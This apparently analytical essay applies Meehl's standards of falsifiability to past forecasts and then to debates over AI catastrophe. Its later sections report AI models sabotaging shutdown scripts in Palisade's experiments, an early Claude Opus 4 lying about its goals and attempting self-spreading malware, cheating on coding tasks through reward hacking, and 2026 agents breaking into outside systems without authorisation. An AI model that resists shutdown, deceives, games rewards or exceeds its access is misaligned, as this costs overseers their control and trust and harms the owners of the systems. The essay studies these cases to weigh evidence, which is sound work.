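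In Meehl's account, a good amendment to a theory leads to new predictions that pass their tests, and it draws on ideas already in the theory. He also warned against "gerrymandering". If a theory fails for one group of people and its supporters blame some new factor, they have to explain why that factor didn't affect the groups for which the theory succeeded.

Many theories fade without being confirmed or refuted. In 1978 Meehl described how psychologists greet a theory with enthusiasm, respond to bad results with "multiple resort to ad hoc excuses", and finally lose interest. His example was "level of aspiration", which was a major topic in the journals when he was a student and had almost vanished from the textbooks by the 1970s, although nobody had refuted it.

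### Russell's three alternatives

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made an unusually clear forecast in "The Future of Mankind", an essay that UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950. He predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons. The Japan Times (2016) explains that he saw world government as the only alternative to the other two outcomes.

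Russell's three alternatives together excluded the outcome many people expected, that rival states would keep their own weapons and avoid catastrophe. Someone who gave that outcome a 60% chance in 1950 thought Russell had at most a 40% chance of being right. That outcome occurred, so his forecast failed. People could also have confirmed the forecast if either of the two alternatives that left survivors had come true.

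A defender could say that something unforeseeable did occur, but this all-else-equal clause is a weak defence until someone names the event. UnHerd's first suggestion is divine providence, which nobody could test. Mutual deterrence is a better candidate, but it was foreseeable. The American strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars. Another defence is that war was very likely and humanity was lucky. Historians can partly test this by searching the archives for near misses, and they have found some alarming ones, especially from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But in a near miss somebody also stopped in time, which counts against Russell's view that only world government would be enough to prevent war.

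The ideas behind Russell's forecast had some of what Meehl called "money in the bank", a record of successful predictions. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) praised the Franck Report, in which seven scientists warned the American government in June 1945 that an arms race would follow the first use of the bomb. The report said other nations might need "three or four years" to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and about three weeks after Hiroshima. Although hedged, the prediction was impressive, since as late as July 1949 American intelligence analysts considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

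Russell wrote that later years had "horrifyingly verified" the report's warning about an arms race. There was a race, and rivals caught up quickly, as the report had predicted. But this didn't support the further claim that such a race must end in world government or disaster, and that claim proved wrong.

### Snow and statistical certainty

The novelist C. P. Snow had trained as a scientist and served for years as a British official. In a December 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he argued that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear weapons in perhaps six years. He claimed to know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness.

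He told his audience that either the nuclear powers would begin to restrict their weapons, starting with an agreement on tests, or the arms race would accelerate. If it accelerated, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten.

China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel probably had one by 1967, but the "several other states" didn't follow. Perhaps a dozen could have built one, as Snow claimed, and chose not to. No nuclear weapon exploded by 1970 except in tests. In 1966 the conventional explosives in two American hydrogen bombs went off after a plane crash in Spain and scattered plutonium. Snow clearly meant nuclear explosions, but he gave no resolution criteria, so someone determined to defend him could count this accident.

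The arms race he feared largely went ahead, so the obvious excuse, that governments took his first option, is weak. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963 but still allowed them underground, and American and Soviet stockpiles grew from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970.

The statistical argument is valid if each weapon has some fixed chance of exploding, but the ten-year limit depends on how large that chance is. During the 1960s the world accumulated at least 300,000 weapon-years (one warhead existing for one year is one weapon-year). For an explosion to be 95% likely in that time, each warhead would need about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding every year. The world has since accumulated well over a million more weapon-years without an unintended nuclear explosion. If each warhead had that yearly chance of exploding, the probability of such a record would be less than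 1 in 20,000. This calculation treats explosions as independent accidents, so it doesn't cover war, but accidents were the part of Snow's claim that most resembled a statistical law.

His defenders could argue that the odds changed when American engineers began fitting better safety devices, such as electronic locks, to warheads in the 1960s. This amendment is better than most because people can check it, by testing whether the locks work and comparing serious accidents before and after. But the amended theory no longer predicts an explosion within ten years or any other set period.

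### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, made a forecast over a much longer period. The researchers built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry. No outcome before 2072 can refute this forecast, and even after that a defender could say that the trends had changed.

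Critics often accuse the book of predicting that the world would run out of oil by 1992. The accusation comes from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. For oil the table gave 20 years, or 50 if there was five times as much. It showed what would follow from each assumption without forecasting that either was true. But even the larger assumption was too low. The table put known reserves at 455 billion barrels. Between 1972 and 2020 the world burned roughly 1.3 trillion barrels, and in 2020 it reported another 1.7 trillion in reserve. Together these are more than six times the original figure.

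*The Limits to Growth* stated in 1972 that its model's curves were not exact predictions for particular years. This is a fair defence against complaints about its numbers, because the caveat came before the results. But the same caveat means that a match in a given year shouldn't count as evidence for the model.

Supporters have nevertheless counted matches between the scenarios and later data as evidence for the theory. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared 30 years of data with three of the scenarios and found that the "standard run", in which nothing important changes, fitted best. But up to 2000 that run shows population, industry and pollution all rising, as anyone extending the trends of 1970 would have predicted. The theory differs from such an extrapolation in predicting a collapse, which comes later in the run.

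Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison used four scenarios from a later edition, and two fitted the data best. In one, resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run, and growth ends in a collapse caused by pollution. In the other, technology improves extremely fast, and the decline is milder. Because these two were chosen after seeing the data, their fit is only limited evidence for them. But they also provide a new prediction, since in both scenarios growth in industrial output and food stops within about a decade of 2021. If industrial output and food are still growing strongly in 2040, either scenario will be hard to defend.

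### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought a growing population would make resources scarcer, while the economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make them cheaper. In 1980 Simon offered to bet on any raw material. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the $1,000 bundle cost more, adjusted for inflation, on 29 September 1990, and they would pay him the difference if it cost less.

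World population grew by about 800 million during the decade, but the bundle's real price fell by 58%. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The bet had clear resolution criteria, but it tested only a directional prediction, the kind Meehl complained about. The winner also depended on the decade. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) applied the same bet to every ten-year period from 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about 60% of them. There are about a hundred such periods, but most overlap, so they provide only about as much evidence as ten separate decades.

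If past experience gave a price rise about a 60% chance, it gave a fall about a 40% chance. If Ehrlich's theory gave a rise a 90% chance and a fall only 10%, the fall was about four times as likely on past experience as on his theory. This is real evidence against the theory, though weaker than the bet's fame suggests. The size of the fall strengthens the evidence somewhat, because a loss of more than half is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a loss of 2%.

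Ehrlich blamed the recession of the early 1980s, which had reduced demand for metals. This excuse could be tested, and the evidence counted against it. By 1990 the American economy had been growing for more than seven years, and the metals were still cheap. He also said that metal prices were a poor measure of the harm he was worried about, which may be true, although he had helped to choose the metals.

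In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider made new predictions, as Meehl would have wanted, by proposing 15 bets for the next decade. They bet, among other things, that the world would be warmer, with more carbon dioxide in the air and less cropland per person. Some of these bets were hardly risky. Carbon dioxide had risen every year since continuous measurements began in 1958, so almost anyone would have predicted another rise. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself, for example on life expectancy. Life expectancy had been rising for most of the century, so that bet wasn't very risky either.

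### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers warned that unrepaired programs would miscalculate or stop. Others went much further, including the economist Edward Yardeni, who put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The world economy grew by more than 4% that year.

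The usual explanation is that the repairs worked. This is a legitimate defence for the programmers, because their forecast was about what would happen without repairs. They could also test it in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, and many programs failed when they did. Yardeni can't use this defence so easily, because he knew about the repairs and still expected a recession, doubting that people would finish them in time. He can say that the repairs went better than he had expected, and people can check that against the progress reports of the time.

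It is harder to tell how bad things would have been without the repairs. The economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia started late and did much less, as did many small businesses, yet they had few serious problems. If unrepaired computers were going to bring down an economy, it should have happened there. But the comparison is imperfect, because some of these places depended less on computers and many used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. They could also fix a failed program in January with methods that others had spent years developing.

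An unrepaired flaw in a program at a Sheffield hospital laboratory miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, more than 150 women were told they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome when the risk was high. Staff didn't discover the error until May 2000. Such flaws sometimes did serious harm, but evidence from the comparison countries gives little support to forecasts of general collapse.

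### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast is self-defeating if people believe it and act to make it false. The sociologist Robert Merton described the problem in 1936, using the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. The prediction helped persuade workers to organise, and unions then won them higher wages.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast itself. For example, a dam might have a 40% chance of failing if nobody warns the town below, and the town might make more repairs the more alarming the warning is. Suppose that announcing a probability p changes the true chance to 0.4 × (1 − p). A forecast of 40% is then wrong, because it lowers the chance to 24%, but a forecast of 29% is almost exactly right, because it lowers the chance to 28.4%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent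 forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with what they hear.

If people's reactions to a forecast aren't smooth, there may be no single probability that stays correct once it is announced. Suppose the town does nothing unless it hears a figure above 20%, and then makes repairs that cut the chance of failure from 40% to 5%. A forecast of 40% makes the true chance 5%, while a forecast of 5% leaves it at 40%, and no other single number is right either. The forecaster can instead give two numbers, a 40% chance of failure without repairs and a 5% chance with them, which stay true whatever the town decides.

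A forecaster can legitimately claim "our warning prevented it" only if they said beforehand that the disaster depended on inaction, people then took the relevant action, and there is a comparison case in which people didn't. The table shows why the comparison matters. It assumes that a real danger causes disaster 80% of the time without action and 10% of the time with it, and that if the warning was a false alarm, the chance of disaster is 2% whether or not people act.

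| What happens | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it was a false alarm | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town acts and is safe | 90% | 98% | False alarm, by 1.1 to one |
| One town doesn't act and is safe | 20% | 98% | False alarm, by about five to one |
| Three towns don't act and all are safe | 0.8% | 94% | False alarm, by about 118 to one |
| One town doesn't act and has a disaster | 80% | 2% | Real danger, by 40 to one |

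If a town acts on a warning and stays safe, its safety is almost no evidence of whether the forecast was right, so it doesn't justify critics in mocking the warning.

Sometimes there is no other case to compare it with. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. Because no one could observe an Earth without the restrictions, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated one with a computer model and calculated that about two thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

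A calculation like this is only as trustworthy as the theory behind it, and this theory had an excellent record. Its one great failure was that nobody predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985. Susan Solomon and others then amended the theory, proposing that reactions on icy clouds were releasing destructive forms of chlorine there. The amendment led to a new prediction, that levels of chlorine monoxide would be high where ozone was vanishing, and measurements from aircraft confirmed it in 1987.

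Russell and Snow have no comparable defence. Their warnings may have added to the fear of nuclear war, and that fear may have made leaders more careful. But nobody can compare our world with one that ignored the warnings, and no theory of international politics is as reliable as atmospheric chemistry. Russell's forecast also allowed only one way to avoid disaster, which the world did not take.

### Recording the excuses in advance

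Most of these disputes arose because people decided what a failure meant after they had seen it. In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) describes the same problem in consciousness research and calls it a "one-way evidential ratchet". Supporters credit a successful prediction to their whole theory but blame a failed one on an auxiliary assumption, such as the choice of brain region or statistical method.

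His main example is a 2025 experiment by the Cogitate Consortium, which tested two leading theories of consciousness against each other. The researchers had stated beforehand what would count as passing or failing. They had also said that they could test each theory's claims about the brain but not easily its mathematical or computational core, and that supporters might respond to bad results by revising the claims about the brain and keeping the core. They hadn't settled which part of a theory a success would support.

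Chis-Ciure proposes that, before an experiment, researchers list every possible outcome, including an inconclusive one. In this list, which he calls the Measure Centrality Index 2.0, they record what each outcome would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change. Under his Reach Principle, a success may support a part of the theory only if a matching failure would have counted against that part or something at least as deep.

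By the rules of probability, a forecaster who would raise her estimate after a hit must lower it after a miss. For the same reason, any theory that could gain support from one result could lose some from another, though the two effects needn't be equally strong.

The principle doesn't require a failed prediction to hurt a theory badly or force anyone to abandon it, so it can accommodate the discovery of Neptune, which looks like a counterexample. Finding the planet was a triumph for Newton's theory, yet if the Berlin observers had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed Le Verrier's calculations or his assumption of a single planet long before they blamed Newton. A failed search should still have lowered their confidence in Newton's theory slightly. If they had insisted that it couldn't count against the theory at all, they would have had no right to count the discovery in its favour.

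Ehrlich and Simon could have drawn up a record like this in 1980, with the 20% margin as an agreed convention.

| Real price of the metals in 1990 | What it counts against | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Up by more than 20% | Simon's view that ingenuity outpaces demand within ten years | Simon withdraws the ten-year claim |
| Within 20% of the 1980 price | Neither view | Nothing |
| Down by more than 20% | Ehrlich's view that population growth makes metals scarcer within ten years | Ehrlich withdraws the ten-year claim |

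Under this record, Ehrlich couldn't have blamed the recession and kept the ten-year claim. Simon's win would also have supported only the claim about ten years, not his general view. He believed that shortages raise prices for a while and that high prices then spur people to find substitutes, so he could have explained a loss without giving up the general view. By the Reach Principle, a win therefore couldn't support that view either.

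The method allows a theory to be revised, but the revised version is a successor. It keeps only the support for the parts that haven't changed, and the old version's failure stays on the record. By this standard, the later dates that the AI Futures Project now gives for *AI 2027*'s events are a new forecast that has to be tested separately.

Chis-Ciure deliberately limits what the index covers. It doesn't measure the strength of evidence, and it governs public claims rather than beliefs. Supporters can also protect a theory's core by agreeing to risk only minor assumptions, though their successes then support only those assumptions. He sets a stricter condition for the rare test meant to be decisive. Supporters must list in advance every response they would allow themselves after a failure, and each response must abandon or narrow the claim. Russell could have met this condition by listing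 the events he would accept as "unforeseeable" and agreeing that he would be wrong if none of them happened by 2000.

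## Do arguments for AI catastrophe exclude anything?

Russell committed himself to three outcomes and a date, so events could prove him wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that events could not do the same to the best-known case for an AI catastrophe. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they mention that their critics think what they are doing will destroy the world. They have a stake in the question, but that doesn't make them wrong.

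Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

### The charge

Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about systems that are earlier and weaker than a superintelligence. If the theory predicts nothing about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing superintelligence that has turned on its makers. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theories had always been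 compatible with the evidence.

Part of the essay conflicts with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues write that if the theory were right, we would expect to catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. They also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite points to the opposite conclusion. If present evidence can count against the theory, it is falsifiable. The charge is stronger against the way people use the theory. If they count every misbehaving model as a success for it and dismiss every well-behaved one as too primitive to matter, they are making a Lakatosian defence of a theory with few successful risky predictions.

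Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make similar criticisms of academic writing on AI and existential risk. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, found by searching two academic databases in September 2024, and describe "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many papers gave dates or probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence without clearly defining it, and almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. Their criticism closest to Meehl's is that writers who warn of a sudden loss of control don't make clear which signs to look for.

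At least one argument for AI catastrophe does exclude something. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. If people are still running the world in 2101, he is wrong, although nobody will be able to check that for a long time. Bareis and colleagues, who included Dung's paper in their review, therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Their review also covers only journal articles, and much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and forecasts such as *AI 2027*.

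### Predicting the end but not the way there

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict how a contest with a superintelligence would end without predicting what happens on the way. On their book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare such a contest to a game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. We could easily predict that Stockfish would win, but we couldn't predict its moves, because doing so would require us to play at least as well as it does. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

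They are right that an end can be easier to predict than the path to it, but people trust the forecast about Stockfish because it has passed many tests. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 800 points below an opponent should score about one point in every hundred games. A spectator who thought the two were evenly matched would expect about 50, so even a short match would show whether the spectator or the ratings were wrong.

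The chess forecast also makes some positions along the way improbable. If an amateur is a queen ahead after thirty moves, a spectator who expected the program to win should start to doubt it, even without having predicted any moves. Most forecasts of an outcome are like this. A doctor who expects an untreated disease to kill a patient may not know when, but can usually describe how the patient will get worse.

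Some dangers give no sign beforehand. A stick of dynamite looks much the same a year before it explodes as it does a second before. We know it is dangerous because other sticks have exploded and chemists understand why. No superintelligence has ever competed with humanity, so the argument for catastrophe has to get its support from earlier signs or from tests of its premises.

The comparison also leaves out the most disputed premise, which is about what goals a superintelligence would have. Everyone knows that a chess program's goal is to checkmate its opponent. The comparison supports only the claim that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, not that humans will die as a result. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

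In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state a similar claim in general form. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity. They take no position on whether this is true, but ask what a formal model would need to help evaluate the arguments for it. They also raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the underlying dynamics, whether or not the danger is real.

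In a simple simulated world, an AI can't wipe out humanity by a method the programmer never thought of, because the simulation contains only what the programmer put in. If the programmer adds a method and the AI uses it, the result shows little about the real world. So a simple simulation in which everyone survives is no reason for reassurance. But if science really can't detect the danger, people who are nearly certain of it can't have got their certainty from science, and they need to explain where it came from.

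### What the theory makes improbable

Meehl would have asked which observations, before a catastrophe, would be improbable if the argument were true. Yudkowsky and Soares have given some answers, though usually not as predictions.

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that there won't be a "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend, what they train an AI to do, and the motives it ends up with. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would enjoy ice cream.

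Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. Barnett and colleagues think this is much closer to how a person learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

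The two sides disagree about something researchers can already observe. Suppose a developer trains a model never to deceive its users, and independent testers then put it in 1,000 situations unlike any in its training, where deception would help it finish a task. Barnett and colleagues might predict at most 20 deceptions, and Yudkowsky and Soares more than 100. A count of 5 would then be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, and a count of 300 would be evidence against Barnett and colleagues. I invented these ranges to show the form such a test could take, and a serious test would cover many traits and models.

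A sharper prediction comes from Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on AI. According to one of them, once an AI understands that it is a program running on a computer people can switch off, we should expect it by default to look for ways to prevent this. On this view, an AI that understands its situation and has a chance to stop people from switching it off is unlikely to usually let them do it.

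Experiments have given mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind read one model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the sabotage stopped. But Palisade found that some models still sabotaged the script after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

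If adding a sentence to the instructions stops a model from resisting shutdown, the resistance looks more like a misunderstanding than a drive for self-preservation. The cases where resistance persisted are harder to explain this way. A defender of the theory can also suggest that a model that suspects it is being tested will allow the shutdown in order to look safe. That may be true, but then the defender should explain in advance how researchers could tell a model that is pretending from one that isn't.

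### Six cases of bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares offer more evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on the book's website. They accept that most AIs are helpful to most people most of the time. But an AI with strange drives could be helpful in ordinary conditions too, so they recommend looking at unusual, high-pressure ones. Their six cases include an early version of Claude Opus 4 lying about its goals and trying to write self-spreading malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots encouraging users' delusions. They think these cases are just what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and very different from what we would see if it were easy to make AIs nice.

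Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is human, not alien. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and language models learned from human writing. Suppose the chance of seeing a list like this is 60% if AIs have alien drives, 60% if they have picked up human vices, and 5% if it is easy to make them nice. The list then favours either of the first two theories over the third by 12 to one, but gives no reason to prefer alien drives to human vices.

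The difference may not matter much for safety. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be very dangerous. This is reasonable, but it is a different argument from the book's. Someone who adopts it gives up the claim that the six cases support alien drives in particular.

Another commenter disputes how much credit anyone deserves for predicting that AIs would cheat. In 1998 researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting a reward each time it turned towards the goal. In 2004 a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight stretch. By then, anyone who knew the field would have expected AIs to exploit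 badly designed rewards, so predicting it was about as risky as predicting some rain in April.

### Can good behaviour count against the theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that if a company trains a model until it sounds friendly, its friendly answers show very little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner would do the same.

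We trust the colleague mainly because we have known many people and almost none were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, so the comparison doesn't settle what to believe about it. But it does expose a weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that most possible goals compatible with playing a friendly role would lead to disaster if an AI pursued them hard enough. Counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce, just as counting possible reasons to bake cookies doesn't show why a colleague baked them.

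Counting bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour can still be fair. Suppose a well-meaning AI behaves well in 99% of difficult tests and one with strange drives behaves well in 95%. A single failure favours strange drives by five to one, while a single success favours good intentions by only 1.04 to one. But if the tests were independent, a hundred successes in a row would favour good intentions by about 62 to one.

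Tests of one model are seldom independent, because a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others. So the true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. But it can't be zero for someone who treats failures in the same tests as evidence. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also warns that lessons from language models may not apply to superintelligence, because a later breakthrough or an AI's changes to itself could make them irrelevant. If so, the six cases may be irrelevant too.

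The theory's supporters have made riskier predictions about when powerful AI will arrive. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and Soares lead, writes that it "would be uncomfortable ruling out" the arrival of AI more capable than any human within a year or two. That hedge excludes nothing. MIRI adds that it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away, which does exclude something, though only weakly. But even if this forecast proved correct, it wouldn't favor the theory over the views of Barnett and colleagues, who are trying to automate the economy and don't dispute that AI will become very powerful.

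### What the optimists exclude

The same test applies to people who expect AI to go well. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They point out that language models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also think the most plausible future dangers are ones we have already seen on a small scale, such as flattery and reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how people score its work.

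This view makes some observations improbable. Serious misbehaviour shouldn't become more frequent from one generation of models to the next while developers are trying hard to remove it, and a major disaster shouldn't come from a kind of behaviour nobody had seen before. But Barnett and colleagues, who ask Yudkowsky and Soares for testable predictions, offer few that are specific enough to be proved wrong. They give no rates or dates, so if one generation turned out worse than the last, they could reply that developers needed another round of fixes.

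Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that estimates of extinction are too unreliable for policy, have been more specific. They think AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives their timescale for AI's transformative effects as "over decades". If "decades" means at least two and the count starts in 2025, their forecast rules out AI transforming the economy before 2045. To make this testable, they would have to define a transformation, for example as three consecutive years in which the world economy grows by at least 10%.

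An economic transformation would refute Narayanan and Kapoor as soon as it happened. Suppose they give it a 3% chance by 2035 and a rival gives it 50%. The evidence would favour the rival by about 17 to one if the transformation happened by then, but would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by only about two to one if it didn't. They have therefore taken a risk, although they can't expect much credit for each year without a transformation.

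Their 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, contains predictions that people can check sooner. They predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Many people who expect superintelligence would predict the opposite, so these predictions are risky in Meehl's sense. The predictions still need resolution criteria. If an AI talks someone into giving to charity, for example, the two sides may disagree about whether the donor acted against her own interests.

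Other parts of their position exclude much less. Narayanan's slide on catastrophic risks reads "We have work to do but we're on track", but doesn't specify what would count as being off track. He summarises the future of work, presumably as a joke, by saying that everything will change yet mostly stay the same, which is compatible with any future labour market.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. They say its core is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, rather than any particular effect. This looks much like a hard core with a protective belt around it. If AI caused mass unemployment in 2030, they could give up their prediction about jobs and keep the causal account. They couldn't keep the account after a sudden leap to superintelligence,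 because they explicitly reject such scenarios.

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work Bareis and colleagues discuss, argues that growth in AI's abilities will run into limits, such as the difficulty of making transistors smaller. If he is right, there won't be a long period of accelerating growth that ends with machines as far above us as we are above mice. But no one could call this prediction wrong until someone specified how long and how fast the growth would have to be.

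The table lists the clearest commitments on each side.

| Claim | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't predict what motives training will produce (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Models reliably keep intended traits in unfamiliar situations | No date |
| An AI that understands its situation resists shutdown by default (Arbital) | Such AIs usually allow shutdown when they could prevent it | As soon as such AIs exist |
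| AI permanently disempowers humanity (Dung) | People are still in control | 2101 |
| Developers can find and fix problems as AI improves (Barnett and colleagues) | Serious misbehaviour becomes more frequent despite repeated fixes | No date |
| AI's transformative effects take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI transforms the economy within a few years | Before about 2045 |
| AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections (Narayanan and Kapoor) | It clearly beats them | No date |

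### The agent incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. How much these incidents support the pessimists or their critics depends on what each side had written beforehand. The agents did something that their developers hadn't approved and that most people would find alarming, but that isn't enough to count the incidents as a victory for the pessimists.

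Yudkowsky and Soares had written that companies wouldn't get the AIs they were trying to train, and had listed cases of deception, cheating and attempted malware. Agents that break into other people's systems fit this very well. But Yudkowsky and Soares had also divided the future into a time before AI can escape and kill everyone, and a time after, when any attempt would succeed. An agent that escapes and does limited damage doesn't fit neatly into either period. They can place it in the earlier one, since it couldn't have killed everyone, but the division then gives little guidance about what happens in that period.

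Barnett and colleagues had expected an intermediate period in which AIs are "powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others", and people observe problems and correct them. The incidents fit this too. If an agent broke in to get a better score on its task, it was reward hacking, which they had named as one of the most plausible dangers. They would find it harder to explain an agent that broke in to gain resources and hide from its developers, though human criminals do the same.

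Neither side had ruled out the incidents. Suppose a pessimist would have given a 90% chance of at least one by the end of 2026, and an optimist 70%. The incidents then favour the pessimist by only about 1.3 to one. An absence of incidents would have favoured the optimist by three to one, so the pessimist was taking the greater risk. But neither side published such figures, and anyone who supplies them now will find it hard to avoid choosing figures that suit them.

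Interpreting incidents after they happen can't make up for failing to say in advance what would count against a forecast. A pessimist who calls the incidents confirmation has to explain why a year without them would have counted against the pessimistic view. An optimist who calls them the ordinary troubles of a new technology has to say how many more incidents, and how serious, would count against the optimistic view.

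The two theories differ on what happens after developers respond, which makes that a better test. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the rate of unauthorised access should fall as developers correct their training and security, including in tests that the agents cannot recognise as tests. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, developers may suppress the behaviour they see, but it should keep returning in new forms as agents become more capable. Researchers could count incidents per million hours of agents' work, using the same definition of an incident for each generation of models. Before the next generation appears, each side could announce the range it predicts.

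### Does it matter if a warning can't be tested early?

Some defenders of the argument for catastrophe think critics are asking for the wrong kind of evidence. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that many arguments about AI have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. The commenter adds that when researchers do produce the behaviour in a small experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial, although the experiment was meant only to show that such behaviour is plausible.

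An argument can support a conclusion that nobody can yet test. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. Thermometers couldn't confirm this at the time, and it was 1938 before the engineer Guy Callendar made a serious case that warming had begun. But people could already check an essential premise of Arrhenius's argument, because John Tyndall had shown in his laboratory around 1860 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation.

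A valid argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises allow. If it needs three independent premises that are each 90% likely, it supports a probability of about 73% for the conclusion. Someone who is 99% sure of the conclusion based on this argument must be more than 99% sure of each premise. The premise about training is the easiest to test today, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of it before the tests.

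*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that a theory of how AI learns should make testable predictions about earlier systems. It also argues for caution about high probabilities of doom, because people who expect a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. But it doesn't treat this disagreement as strong evidence against the danger, because the field is still young.

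Meehl's measure concerns how much credit a theory has earned. How easily a claim can be refuted has no bearing on whether it is true. A sealed letter that nobody will read until 2100 may contain a correct forecast. Ease of refutation also doesn't determine how much a claim matters, since a small chance of extinction deserves more attention than a precise forecast of next month's rainfall. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has earned some credit from AI's bad behaviour in unusual conditions, but not enough to justify near certainty that everyone will die.

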